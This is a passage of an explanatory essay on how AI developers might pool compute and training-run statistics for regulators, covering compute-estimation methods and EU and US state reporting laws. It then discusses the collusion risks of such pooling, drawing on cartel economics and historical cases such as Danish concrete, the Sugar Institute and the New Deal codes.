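# Industry-run pooling of AI compute and training-run statistics: regulatory reporting and the risk of collusion

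## What would AI companies pool, and what do governments already receive?

Under industry-run pooling of AI compute and training-run statistics, competing AI developers would send figures about their computing power to a common collector, which would combine the figures or pass them on to a government. This is still only an idea for AI, but trade associations in many older industries collect production figures from their members in a similar way. Courts and economists have argued for about a century over when this serves the public rather than only the members.

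Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. A training run is one continuous process of fitting an AI model to data on a cluster of chips. Training-run statistics record how much compute a run took, when it started, how long it lasted, how many chips it used, and what it was for. A data pool is an arrangement for combining these figures, and the pool's administrator is the body that collects, checks and releases them.

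Governments take an interest in compute because it is the easiest part of AI development to observe from outside. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to control, while chips are physical objects that come from a very concentrated supply chain and are housed by the thousand in large data centres that use a lot of power (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Compute is also a rough guide to capability, since models tend to perform better when developers train them with more of it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, therefore recommends using a compute threshold to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and warns against treating it as a measure of danger.

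Rivals are at least as interested in the figures as regulators are, because the figures show what each developer is building, on what scale and by when. Companies that can watch each other this closely find it easier to hold back output together, which competition law exists largely to prevent. This concern arose in 2026 in a dispute over whether frontier AI companies may coordinate the pace of development.

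### Compute and how to estimate it

People use the word "compute" for both hardware and the amount of work the hardware does. Regulators measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetical step on numbers with a decimal point. This unit is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

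Distance is speed multiplied by time, and an estimate of training compute follows the same logic:

compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip × utilisation × running time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips lose the rest while waiting for memory and for each other. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models, and its methods page, *Estimation*, gives typical utilisation in large training runs as around 30 to 50%.

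Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 35% utilisation, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of Nvidia's H100. The run then uses 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000, or about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The total would be 2.3 × 10^26 at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%, so someone who knows the chips and the dates but has to guess the utilisation can still estimate the total to within a factor of two.

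The same cluster performs 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations per second. At that rate, it would pass the European legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the fourth day and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in three American states after about 33 days.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the model's design. For a typical large language model, it is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods. In one of their worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

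Outsiders often have to estimate training compute from very little information. Epoch AI estimated that ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP to train, based on a blog post's remark that training had taken roughly 2,500 chip-days and on an assumed number format and utilisation of 30%. Many recent models lack even that much disclosure, so Epoch AI grades its estimates by reliability. With 90% confidence, it expects "confident" entries to be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of about 31. Its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, is graded "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports. A pool could replace such a guess with a figure accurate to within a few tens of per cent.

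### What a rival would learn from each figure

Compute per completed run is probably the least sensitive item. It reveals a model's scale and, to anyone who knows what chips cost to run, roughly what the run cost. But once a model is on sale, competitors can infer some of this from its performance, and Epoch AI has a procedure for estimating compute from benchmark scores. The figure is much more sensitive before the model is released, when competitors have no scores to work from.

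Information about planned runs is different because developers would get it before anyone had spent the money, when it could still change their decisions. A developer that knew none of its rivals intended to train anything above, say, 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the coming year would know that it could postpone its own larger run without falling behind.

Cluster capacity is like the size of a factory. At 35% utilisation, the example cluster can deliver at most about 1.1 × 10^27 useful operations in a year, so a rival that knows this figure can put an upper limit on what the cluster's owner might train. The figure also stays useful to competitors for longer than most other statistics, because data centres take a long time to build and capacity therefore changes slowly.

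A training run's start date, combined with its planned compute and the cluster's capacity, gives its end date. A run of 10^27 FLOP on the example cluster takes about 331 days, so if it starts on 1 January it ends in late November, and a competitor can begin to guess at the launch date. The formula links all these statistics, so anyone who knows all but one of its terms can solve for the missing one.

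A rival can infer how a company is doing commercially from how it splits compute between training and serving customers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that for widely used systems, the compute spent on answering users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. A company that moves chips from training to serving has either more demand than it expected or less research under way. If developers had agreed to slow down, the share of chips in training would be among the first numbers they would want from each other, because it is hard to train faster without raising that share.

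Sastry and colleagues list leaks of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing AI through compute. They also say policymakers might use control over compute to change the overall pace of AI progress, though the co-authors disagree a good deal about which of their options are desirable. They had public policy in mind, but a group of companies would need much the same information as a government to change the pace privately.

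### Three routes to a regulator

Under direct reporting, each developer sends its own figures to the regulator. Rivals see them only if the regulator publishes or leaks them. Cloud companies, which rent out the chips, could also report, and Sastry and colleagues list both kinds of reporting as options.

In a one-way pool, developers send their figures to an industry body that acts as administrator. It checks the figures, converts them to a common basis and forwards them to the regulator, either company by company or as totals. The members get nothing back. The risk lies with the administrator and depends on who pays for it, who is on its board, and whether its staff ever go back to work for a member.

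In a two-way pool, the administrator also returns results to the members, such as totals, averages or each company's rank. Members of a voluntary scheme tend to want something in return, and a view of the whole market is the natural reward. Returning results also makes the pool an information exchange in the full sense, because competitors are then passing commercial data to each other through a third party. A one-way pool can become two-way without anyone deciding that it should, for example if the regulator publishes the totals it receives.

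Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids agreements that restrict competition. Competitors who agree to fix prices, limit output or divide markets form a cartel. American courts condemn a bare agreement of this kind under the per se rule, without requiring proof of harm; the European Union's counterpart is a restriction "by object". American courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They usually apply this rule to exchanges of statistics, which can help companies plan as well as collude. But if the purpose of an exchange is to police a secret limit on output, a court will treat it as part of the cartel.

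The choice of route matters a great deal for competition law but less for the regulator, who could in principle receive the same figures through any of the three.

### What governments receive now

The United States had a federal reporting duty for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced what *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes as the first compute threshold in operation. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, models above 10^26 operations had to comply with the order's reporting requirements. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports on large training runs and computing clusters, but it never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration has since set up a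 voluntary regime for frontier models (the most capable models of their time). According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the executive order behind that regime does not fix a compute level and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency. The federal government therefore has no general requirement in force for companies to report compute figures.

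The European Union does require companies to report training compute. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of knowing that it will, whichever comes first. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large run begins, because they have to set aside the chips in advance. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the provider reached it. The company in the earlier example would have to report its figure of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP within two weeks of making the estimate, quite possibly before the run had started. The Commission can therefore receive the kind of information about future plans that a competitor would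 most like to have.

The American states use compute quite differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses it to decide which developers the law covers. The bill defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a "large frontier developer" must also have annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing a model, a developer must publish its release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. None of these disclosures includes a compute figure, even for models trained with far more than 10^26 operations.

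New York copied the thresholds. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed within months with SB 315, which uses the same two tests, 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The periodic duties in Illinois also resemble California's, to judge from Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois adds an independent audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the audit report must cover how far the developer complied and what internal controls it has.

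| Law | Threshold | Content | Recipient | Confidentiality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute | Estimate of training compute and the method behind it, within two weeks; technical documentation on request | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duty on the Commission to protect trade secrets and confidential business information | European Commission |
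| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from the public records law; access to internal-use reports only for staff with a specific need | California Legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries of internal-use assessments every three months; ownership statement every two years | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential channel for the summaries; access only for authorised staff; the office may share with other agencies | Wiley |
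| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months; independent audit report | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the attorney general also receives the audit report | Audit report leaves the developer in redacted form; developer keeps the full copy | Cooley, Morrison Foerster |

Four authorities on two continents thus receive reports from largely the same companies, and only the reports to the Commission include compute. At least in New York, this could change without new legislation. Wiley notes that the state's new office can write rules with additional reporting requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency". Those might well include a requirement to report compute, though nothing suggests that the office plans one.

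Few models reach the regulatory compute thresholds so far, though the number depends heavily on which threshold is used. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, cites an Epoch AI count from June 2025, which found that 12 developers had together made public 33 models that reached the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The American threshold is ten times higher. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models reach it today, and cite a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold covers more models over time because training compute keeps growing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that training compute for notable models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, compute grows tenfold, enough to go from the European threshold to the American one, in about a year and a half.

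All of these laws rely on developers' own reports of their compute. *FLOP around and find out*, a technical post about measuring training workloads, says that the thresholds depend entirely on such reports and that a treaty between rival nations could not. Sastry and colleagues call computing power easy to measure, report and verify. The first two claims are reasonable, but *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's research service, describes unsolved challenges in verifying both declared and undeclared training runs. California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether outsiders could verify that a company or a model falls under the state's law.

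The states have also adopted a limited form of pooling. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. The law forbids the report to include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. New York's office will start a similar report in 2028. These reports cover accidents rather than production, but American AI law already provides for a public body to collect information from competitors and release only the aggregate.

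### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, is an obvious candidate for administrator. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Rijo gives the present membership as six. A new institution, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could take the role instead.

The Forum's publicly known exchanges concern outside threats. In April 2026 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun to share information through the Forum about adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer uses a strong model's answers to train a cheaper model that imitates it. It is adversarial when done without permission and against the terms of service. The companies hope that sharing information, as cybersecurity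 firms do about attacks, will help them detect such attempts, identify who is behind them and block them. The report relies mainly on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

Even this exchange is narrower than the companies would like. According to the same unnamed people, the firms are unsure what existing antitrust guidance allows them to share and would welcome more clarity from the government. They would probably be far more nervous about sharing compute data, because training-run statistics describe their own production, which gets the closest scrutiny under competition law. Data on a copying attempt describe a third party's conduct, which all the members have the same interest in stopping.

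The Frontier Model Forum has worked on compute, though only on how to count it. Its brief *Measuring Training Compute* recommends that developers treat all numerical operations equally, whatever their precision. It would let them use either of the two estimation methods above, and accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%. It also recommends that a developer with several variants of the same underlying model above a threshold should have to report only the best one in a given period, such as every six months. These recommendations cover what a company should tell those entitled to ask, and the brief does not invite members to send their numbers to the Forum.

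AI developers do not appear to have any publicly known pool of compute statistics, at the Forum or elsewhere. The closest thing is a database that Epoch AI, an outside group, compiles from published papers, press reports and its own estimates. Companies submit no confidential data to it.

### What a pool would add to direct reporting

The first benefit of pooling would be more reliable totals. The Commission receives a separate figure for each model, calculated by a method the provider chooses, and accepts errors of up to 30%. Suppose four developers each reported 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The sum is about 1.1 × 10^27, but if all four erred in the same direction, the true total could be anywhere between 0.8 × 10^27 and 1.4 × 10^27. An administrator that received the underlying data (chips, hours, utilisation) could calculate every company's figure in the same way, which would remove the errors caused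 by differences in method, though others would remain.

A pool could also show trends, which current reporting hardly does. A notice to the Commission records when a single model crosses a threshold. It does not show how fast the industry's capacity is growing, how much of that capacity goes to training, or whether either has changed recently. Outside estimates are too coarse to fill the gap. Growth of four to five times a year is a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 per quarter, which is too small to detect with estimates that are uncertain by a factor of three for a single model. A quarterly total could reveal a change of that size if developers reported honestly, so a government would know within months if training sped up or slowed down sharply.

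Neither of these strictly requires an industry body. The AI Act already empowers the Commission to request information from providers, and a regulator with that power could send every developer a quarterly form and add up the figures itself, without rivals handling them. The argument for a pool is stronger where no authority can compel companies to report, as in Washington at present, or where several authorities would otherwise each collect a different part of the data. It is weakest on ensuring that companies report honestly, since an administrator paid by the members can inspect their data centres only as far as they allow.

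An industry body has most to offer on the counting standard. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and the Forum's principles and the Commission's guidelines overlap but differ. Any standard will need frequent revision. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that when legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, made up 90 to 99% of training compute. Developers now rely much more on later stages, such as reasoning training, and on data generated by other models, and the rules often don't count this work. The engineers who run the training are the first to know when a new kind of work starts to use a lot of compute. A pool with a common form could add a line for it in the next quarter, whereas a statute that fixes its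 own definition of training compute would have to be amended.

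## How can shared production figures help competitors collude?

A government could use a pool's quarterly totals to see whether AI training was speeding up, but developers who received the same totals could use them to check on each other. Agreements to limit output have often collapsed because members could not tell who was keeping to them, so anything that makes checking easier also makes collusion easier.

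### The three tasks of a cartel

Firms collude when they coordinate to raise their joint profits, usually at their customers' expense. According to *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021), they must agree on a strategy, monitor whether everyone follows it, and punish anyone who does not.

Competitors who want to collude can find it hard to agree on a price or output level, because many different ones would leave them all better off than open competition. It helps if they can tell each other what they intend to do. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) describes how eight American airlines did this through a jointly owned company that circulated their fares. An airline that wanted to end a discount announced a last date for buying tickets at that price. If its rivals followed, the discount ended. If they didn't, the airline postponed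 or withdrew the date, without having lost any sales. After several such rounds, some discount fares went up by $20 each way in hundreds of city-pair markets. The US Department of Justice brought a price-fixing case, and the airlines agreed to give up the announcements. Developers could use planned training runs in much the same way, since a developer can freely change a plan until it has committed the chips.

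Once the members have agreed, each can earn more by secretly breaking the agreement than by keeping it. The others therefore have to detect cheating and punish it, usually by going back to full competition. Dorner points out that this may simply be the selfish response any competitor would make. A developer that caught a rival exceeding a joint limit would probably start a larger training run of its own, as it would have done without an agreement.

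Figures on past production mainly help competitors detect when one of them breaks a collusive understanding. Overgaard and Møllgaard distinguish this use of past data from talk about future intentions, which helps firms reach an understanding in the first place.

### Secret cheating and false alarms

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, made detecting secret discounts central to the economics of collusion. He assumed that the sellers in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, want to collude, and asked why they so often fail. He answered that a seller can secretly offer a large customer a discount and deny it afterwards. Its rivals can only infer the discount from lost business, but they also lose some business by chance.

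Stigler calculated how much a cheater could gain before its rivals grew suspicious, assuming they ignored any loss of customers within one standard deviation of the normal number. With two sellers and 20 regular buyers, 95% of whom would normally stay with their supplier, a cheater could increase its sales by 6.9%. With 400 buyers, the increase would be only 1.5%, because random variation is proportionally smaller with more customers.

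*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares detecting cheating on a collusive agreement to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50. Losing 20 might be bad luck, since it is only about one and a half standard deviations above the expected number. Losing 400 out of 1,000 is the same rate of loss, but it is nearly seven standard deviations above the expected number, so the player should suspect that the die is unfair. Regular statistics similarly give competitors more data for judging whether a rival is cheating.

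Firms that can inspect each other's output have little need to infer whether rivals are keeping to a collusive agreement. Stigler thought the ideal way to enforce one was to fix market shares, inspect everyone's output and compensate members for departures from their quotas. He wrote that legal cartels used this method widely, but that it was risky for illegal ones because it left traces in the output records. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied collusion among firms that keep their prices secret but can see each other's quantities. They note that economists have written little about this case, although it is the one Stigler described. A two-way pool that gave members each developer's compute figures would allow this kind of inspection, whatever its founders intended.

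Most later theory follows *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984). In its model, each firm knows its own output and the market price but not its rivals' output. Because the price also depends on demand, a firm that sees it fall cannot tell whether a rival has overproduced or customers have bought less. The firms therefore compete for several periods whenever the price falls below a threshold, then go back to cooperating.

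Price wars in this model break out when demand is weak, even though no firm has cheated. The firms have to respond to a low price even when weak demand is probably the cause, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished. Green and Porter contrast this with the usual reading of Stigler, in which a cartel occasionally punishes a firm that has actually cheated. Reliable output figures would let the firms avoid many of these price wars, which would make collusion more profitable and easier to sustain.

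### How soon must cheating come to light?

The speed of reporting matters as well as its accuracy. Let C be a firm's profit per period when every firm keeps to the agreement, D its profit per period while it cheats undetected, and P its profit per period after the agreement has broken down, with D > C > P. Let δ (delta), which lies between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Patient firms have a high δ.

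A firm that always complies earns a stream of profits worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

Suppose that the others discover cheating after L periods and then compete for good. A cheater earns D for L periods and P from then on, which is worth

[D(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L] / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating if C ≥ D − δ^L(D − P). Rearranging gives the condition for a stable agreement:

δ^L ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

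The numerator is what a firm gains in each period by cheating, and the denominator is how far its profit falls when the others find out. Overgaard and Møllgaard derive the same condition in different notation. Because δ is less than 1, δ^L shrinks as the delay L grows, so a long enough delay will break any agreement of this kind.

If C is 10, D is 16, P is 6 and δ is 0.9 per quarter, the right-hand side is 6/10, or 0.6, and complying forever is worth 100.

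| Quarters until discovery (L) | δ^L | Value of cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 70 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.81 | 79 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.73 | 87 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.66 | 94 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.59 | 101 | No |

The agreement holds if firms can detect cheating within four quarters, but fails if detection takes five. More patient firms, with a discount factor δ of 0.95, could sustain the agreement with a delay of up to nine quarters.

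Overgaard and Møllgaard also consider cheating that rivals discover only by luck, with some probability q in each period. The condition then becomes

δ ≥ (D − C) / [(D − C) + q(C − P)]

With the same profits and δ at 0.9, a q of one in six is enough to sustain the agreement. A cheater would then go undetected for about six quarters on average, which is longer than the delay that breaks the agreement in the table. The agreement survives because the cheater might be caught in the first quarter, when it has the most to lose. Occasional random audits can therefore deter cheating about as well as regular reports with a lag of several quarters.

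An agreement can last under these conditions, but firms won't necessarily reach one. Among patient firms, anything from full competition to full collusion can be stable. Firms that cannot sustain the most profitable limit may settle for a looser one, which gives each less reason to cheat.

### A limit on training compute

Suppose several developers agree that none of them will train a model with more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP. One of them secretly starts a 10^27 FLOP run, which takes 331 days on the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example. After a few months of testing, the model goes on sale in the fifth quarter. If the others find out only then, the agreement fails, given the profits in the table.

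Now suppose that a pool reports each developer's largest run every quarter, three months after the quarter ends. If the run begins on the first day of the first quarter, it passes the limit on its hundredth day, in the second quarter. The other developers see this at the end of the third quarter, and the agreement holds. With these numbers, developers can enforce the limit only if they have the pool.

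The profit figures are hypothetical, and the formula fits AI only loosely. A concrete producer that undercuts its rivals wins orders immediately, but an AI developer that exceeds an agreed compute limit earns nothing extra until its model is finished. Rivals who find out during the training run can begin to catch up before the cheater has sold anything. Early reports would therefore deter cheating more than the formula implies.

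The condition applies whatever the firms' reason for limiting output. AI developers might, for example, adopt a pacing agreement, which limits how fast they advance model capabilities, to reduce the risk of accidents. Each would still be tempted to get ahead of the others, so all would need a way to detect developers that broke the agreement. They could use the same statistics for this that a cartel would use to detect cheating.

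A sincere safety pact might need somewhat less monitoring. If developers valued the added safety enough to raise C from 10 to 12, the pact would survive a delay of up to eight quarters. But outsiders can't observe how much a company values safety, and they would see the same exchange of figures whether the pact was meant for safety or collusion.

### Reasons to share that have nothing to do with collusion

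Firms that only want to plan well may also want each other's figures. Each firm forecasts demand imperfectly, and the average of several forecasts is usually more accurate than any one of them. If six developers each estimated demand with an independent error of 30%, the error of their average would be about 12%. Better estimates could help them avoid building unneeded data centres or running short of capacity, which could also benefit customers.

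Xavier Vives showed in *Duopoly Information Equilibrium* (1984) that two firms selling substitutes gain from sharing what they know about demand if they compete by setting prices, but lose from it if they compete by choosing quantities. AI developers do some of both, since they choose how much computing capacity to build and later set prices for using their models. Overgaard and Møllgaard report that a wider survey by Kühn and Vives found results so sensitive to modelling details that competition authorities can draw few clear lessons from them. At the very least, a company's wish to share information is weak evidence that it wants to collude.

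Companies can also use rivals' results to judge their own managers, who should not get credit for an industry-wide boom. An industry average is enough for this, and aggregate figures are often enough for planning too. Few legitimate purposes require a company to know what a particular rival produced last month.

More transparency can weaken a cartel. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed that firms with detailed information about their rivals can cheat more profitably, because they can choose the best time and market to do so. This may explain why some cartels kept members' figures from one another. For example, an AI developer that learned from a pool that all its rivals were between large runs would know that it had an unusually good chance to pull ahead. But the result gives little reassurance about a simple compute limit, which members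 can enforce if they learn only whether someone has exceeded it.

### Evidence from published prices

Denmark's Competition Council believed that secret discounts were preventing proper competition in ready-mixed concrete. In October 1993 it decided to collect actual invoice prices for two standard grades from 18 plants in three regions and to publish each plant's prices about once a quarter, so that builders could use them to bargain.

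Instead, the average price for the two grades rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 2%, according to *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997). The change was sharpest around the Danish city of Aarhus, where four plants in the sample supplied nearly the whole local market. The Council published its first figures in April, and prices at the four plants rose by 20 to 25% between April and July. Their prices had varied by up to 30% around the average in the early months, but by the end of the study the largest discounts had disappeared and the variation was only 2 to 4%.

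Albaek and colleagues tested the obvious alternative explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994, but it stayed below its 1991 level. The plants could also have produced much more, since they had used only about 41% of their capacity in 1987, when output was more than 50% higher. Wages hardly moved, and the price of cement fell.

The regional pattern also suggests that publication raised prices. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the Council covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. In an earlier working-paper version, the same economists found that prices of various grades the Council did not report moved in line with general inflation.

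Albaek and colleagues acknowledge that they had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions where the Council published nothing, so they could not compare the jump with normal movements in the market. This is a serious weakness, and it leaves their case persuasive but short of proof. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996, after it found that list prices and actual prices had converged only because actual prices had risen.

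The companies could hardly have produced these figures on their own. Their trade association told Albaek and colleagues that it did not collect sales prices. A firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to lie about them, and the Council would probably have objected to a private exchange. Overgaard and Møllgaard remark that the ideal collector for a cartel might be a government agency that can prosecute false reports. Competition authorities tend to worry less about older data, but these prices were still of some use to competitors after a delay of about three months.

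Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies of American railways, which found that freight rates rose after Congress made the companies disclose the terms of individual contracts. Chile required petrol stations to report their prices to a public website from 2012. It introduced the scheme in stages, which gave Fernando Luco a comparison that the Danish economists lacked. His 2019 paper, *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, found that stations' margins rose by about a tenth on average, though the effect varied with how actively local drivers searched for cheap petrol.

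Published prices at least let customers shop around. Disclosing training-run statistics would mostly inform competitors, because customers choose a model for its price and quality and have little use for the number of operations that went into training it.

### Evidence from production figures

The Sugar Institute is a closer parallel, because it pooled production data. In 1927, fifteen companies refined cane sugar in the United States, and the three largest made almost 60% of it. The refiners had too much capacity and competed through secret discounts. All but one formed the Institute in January 1928.

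The Sugar Institute's code required members to announce their prices openly and offer no secret discounts, but the Institute never fixed prices or production quotas. Members also sent in figures for production, deliveries and stocks. The staff replaced each company's name with a letter, added up the figures and circulated weekly totals. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) explains how even a total could expose cheating. A refiner could compare its own deliveries with the industry total, and if its share fell, it could infer that someone was giving secret discounts.

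Within a year the industry's Lerner index, which is the gap between price and the cost of producing one more unit, as a share of price, had doubled. It is hard to tell how much the statistics contributed, because the code on discounts took effect at the same time and the Institute also used private investigators. Members also had ordinary business uses for the data. The president of American Sugar Refining, the largest company, testified that without statistics the refiners had been "moving around in the dark", and an executive at a smaller firm used the totals to judge his own company's performance.

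A weekly trade journal had published estimates of sugar production since the 1880s. Analysts could estimate production from customs records of raw sugar imports, since refiners only used raw sugar for refining, but storage times varied, which made weekly estimates unreliable. The Institute's figures were more accurate and showed deliveries state by state. A compute pool would improve on Epoch AI's public estimates in a similar way.

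Members were much less willing to share sales figures. The largest refiners, American and National, refused outright, and so did Arbuckle Brothers, the fifth largest. A big company gives away more information about the market than it gets from small companies in return. The Institute tried giving the sales totals only to members who contributed, but by May 1930 only four southern refiners were still reporting, and it gave up. A pool of compute statistics could face the same problem, since the developer with the most compute would have the least to learn from it.

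Real collusion was also messier than in the models. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, found that members cheated and that the others retaliated only to a limited extent. Members used meetings to interpret the rules, explain moves that might look like cheating and decide whether someone had cheated. They still had to talk, even with shared statistics to discuss. The Department of Justice sued the Institute in March 1931. A district court ruled against it in 1934, the Supreme Court agreed in 1936, and the members dissolved the Institute.

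American carmakers offer a more innocent example. For decades they announced monthly production plans in the trade press up to six months ahead. *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry* (Maura Doyle and Christopher Snyder, 1999) found that when one company announced higher output, its competitors tended to revise their own plans upwards and to produce more. This fits companies learning about demand from each other better than it fits a cartel restricting production. But companies trying to coordinate would also respond to each other's plans, so the pattern does not rule out some coordination.

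### Do the same conditions hold in frontier AI?

The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so a developer that noticed unexpected growth in total compute would have few suspects. Chips, the main input, are also easy to observe. But they are a less certain guide to how much training a developer does than raw sugar was to a refiner's output, because a developer can also use its chips to serve customers, while a refiner could only turn raw sugar into refined sugar.

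Other conditions make collusion harder. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* suggests that the risk may be relatively low at the leading edge of the chip and data-centre supply chain, where technology changes quickly. Many of these markets also have one clear leader, which has less need of a cartel because it can often earn monopoly profits legally from its innovations. The OECD was writing about AI developers' suppliers, but the argument about fast innovation applies to frontier models too.

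Fast innovation changes the detection-lag condition in two ways. It makes future cooperation less valuable, because a breakthrough may overturn the market before the benefits arrive. If each quarter brings a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough that ends all profits from the present market, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the agreement in the table holds only if the other companies detect cheating within two quarters. Innovation can also raise the reward for cheating. If D were 26 instead of 16 and δ were still 0.9, the limit would also be two quarters. A company that expected one secret run to give it a lasting lead might cheat no matter how soon the others would find out.

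By contrast, DRAM, the main working memory in computers, became a commodity. One manufacturer's chips could replace another's, and the industry followed common standards. According to the OECD, this, together with concentrated markets and a lot of information sharing, increased the risk of collusion. Between 1998 and 2002, ten manufacturers including Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Micron coordinated their prices. US authorities fined Infineon $160 million, Hynix $185 million and Samsung $300 million, and some Samsung executives went to prison. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million and gave Micron immunity for reporting the cartel.

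Frontier models differ more than memory chips do in price, speed and what they do well, which would make a price agreement difficult to write and harder to police. A limit on compute avoids much of this difficulty because developers can measure very different models in the same unit. But a developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a better model without using more compute, and the pool's figures will not show the improvement. Competitors could therefore use shared statistics to enforce a limit on the size of training runs much more easily than a limit on what the resulting models can do.

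## What happened when industries controlled their own output?

In July 1933 American cotton mills accepted a limit of 80 hours a week on how long each mill could run its machines, much like a cap on training compute. The limit had the force of law, but the industry had drafted it, and the mills' trade association collected the figures. Sawmills, oil producers and chemical companies have also used pooled statistics to limit output, some under public supervision and some in secret. Defenders of the American public schemes said the aim was economic recovery or conservation rather than higher prices, a claim that can be checked against what the schemes did.

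### Cotton and lumber under the New Deal codes

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 directed manufacturing industries to write "codes of fair competition", which became law once President Roosevelt signed them. Many politicians blamed cut-throat competition for the Depression and hoped higher prices and wages would end it. Kirat and Marty's *From the First World War to the National Recovery Administration (1917-1935)* describes how the war economy of 1917–18 had already strengthened the belief that firms should coordinate by exchanging information, both to be more efficient and to cope with booms and slumps.

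A code authority, usually made up of the industry's own executives, ran each code. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) counts 765 codes, more than 400 of which required companies to file their prices and give notice of any change. Many codes went further. Hosiery makers had to report shipments weekly, and production, costs, stocks and equipment changes monthly. Steelmakers could not build new blast furnaces. The National Recovery Administration (NRA), the agency in charge, received over 700 code applications in the first six weeks and could not review every clause, so the early codes came close to what an unrestricted cartel would have written.

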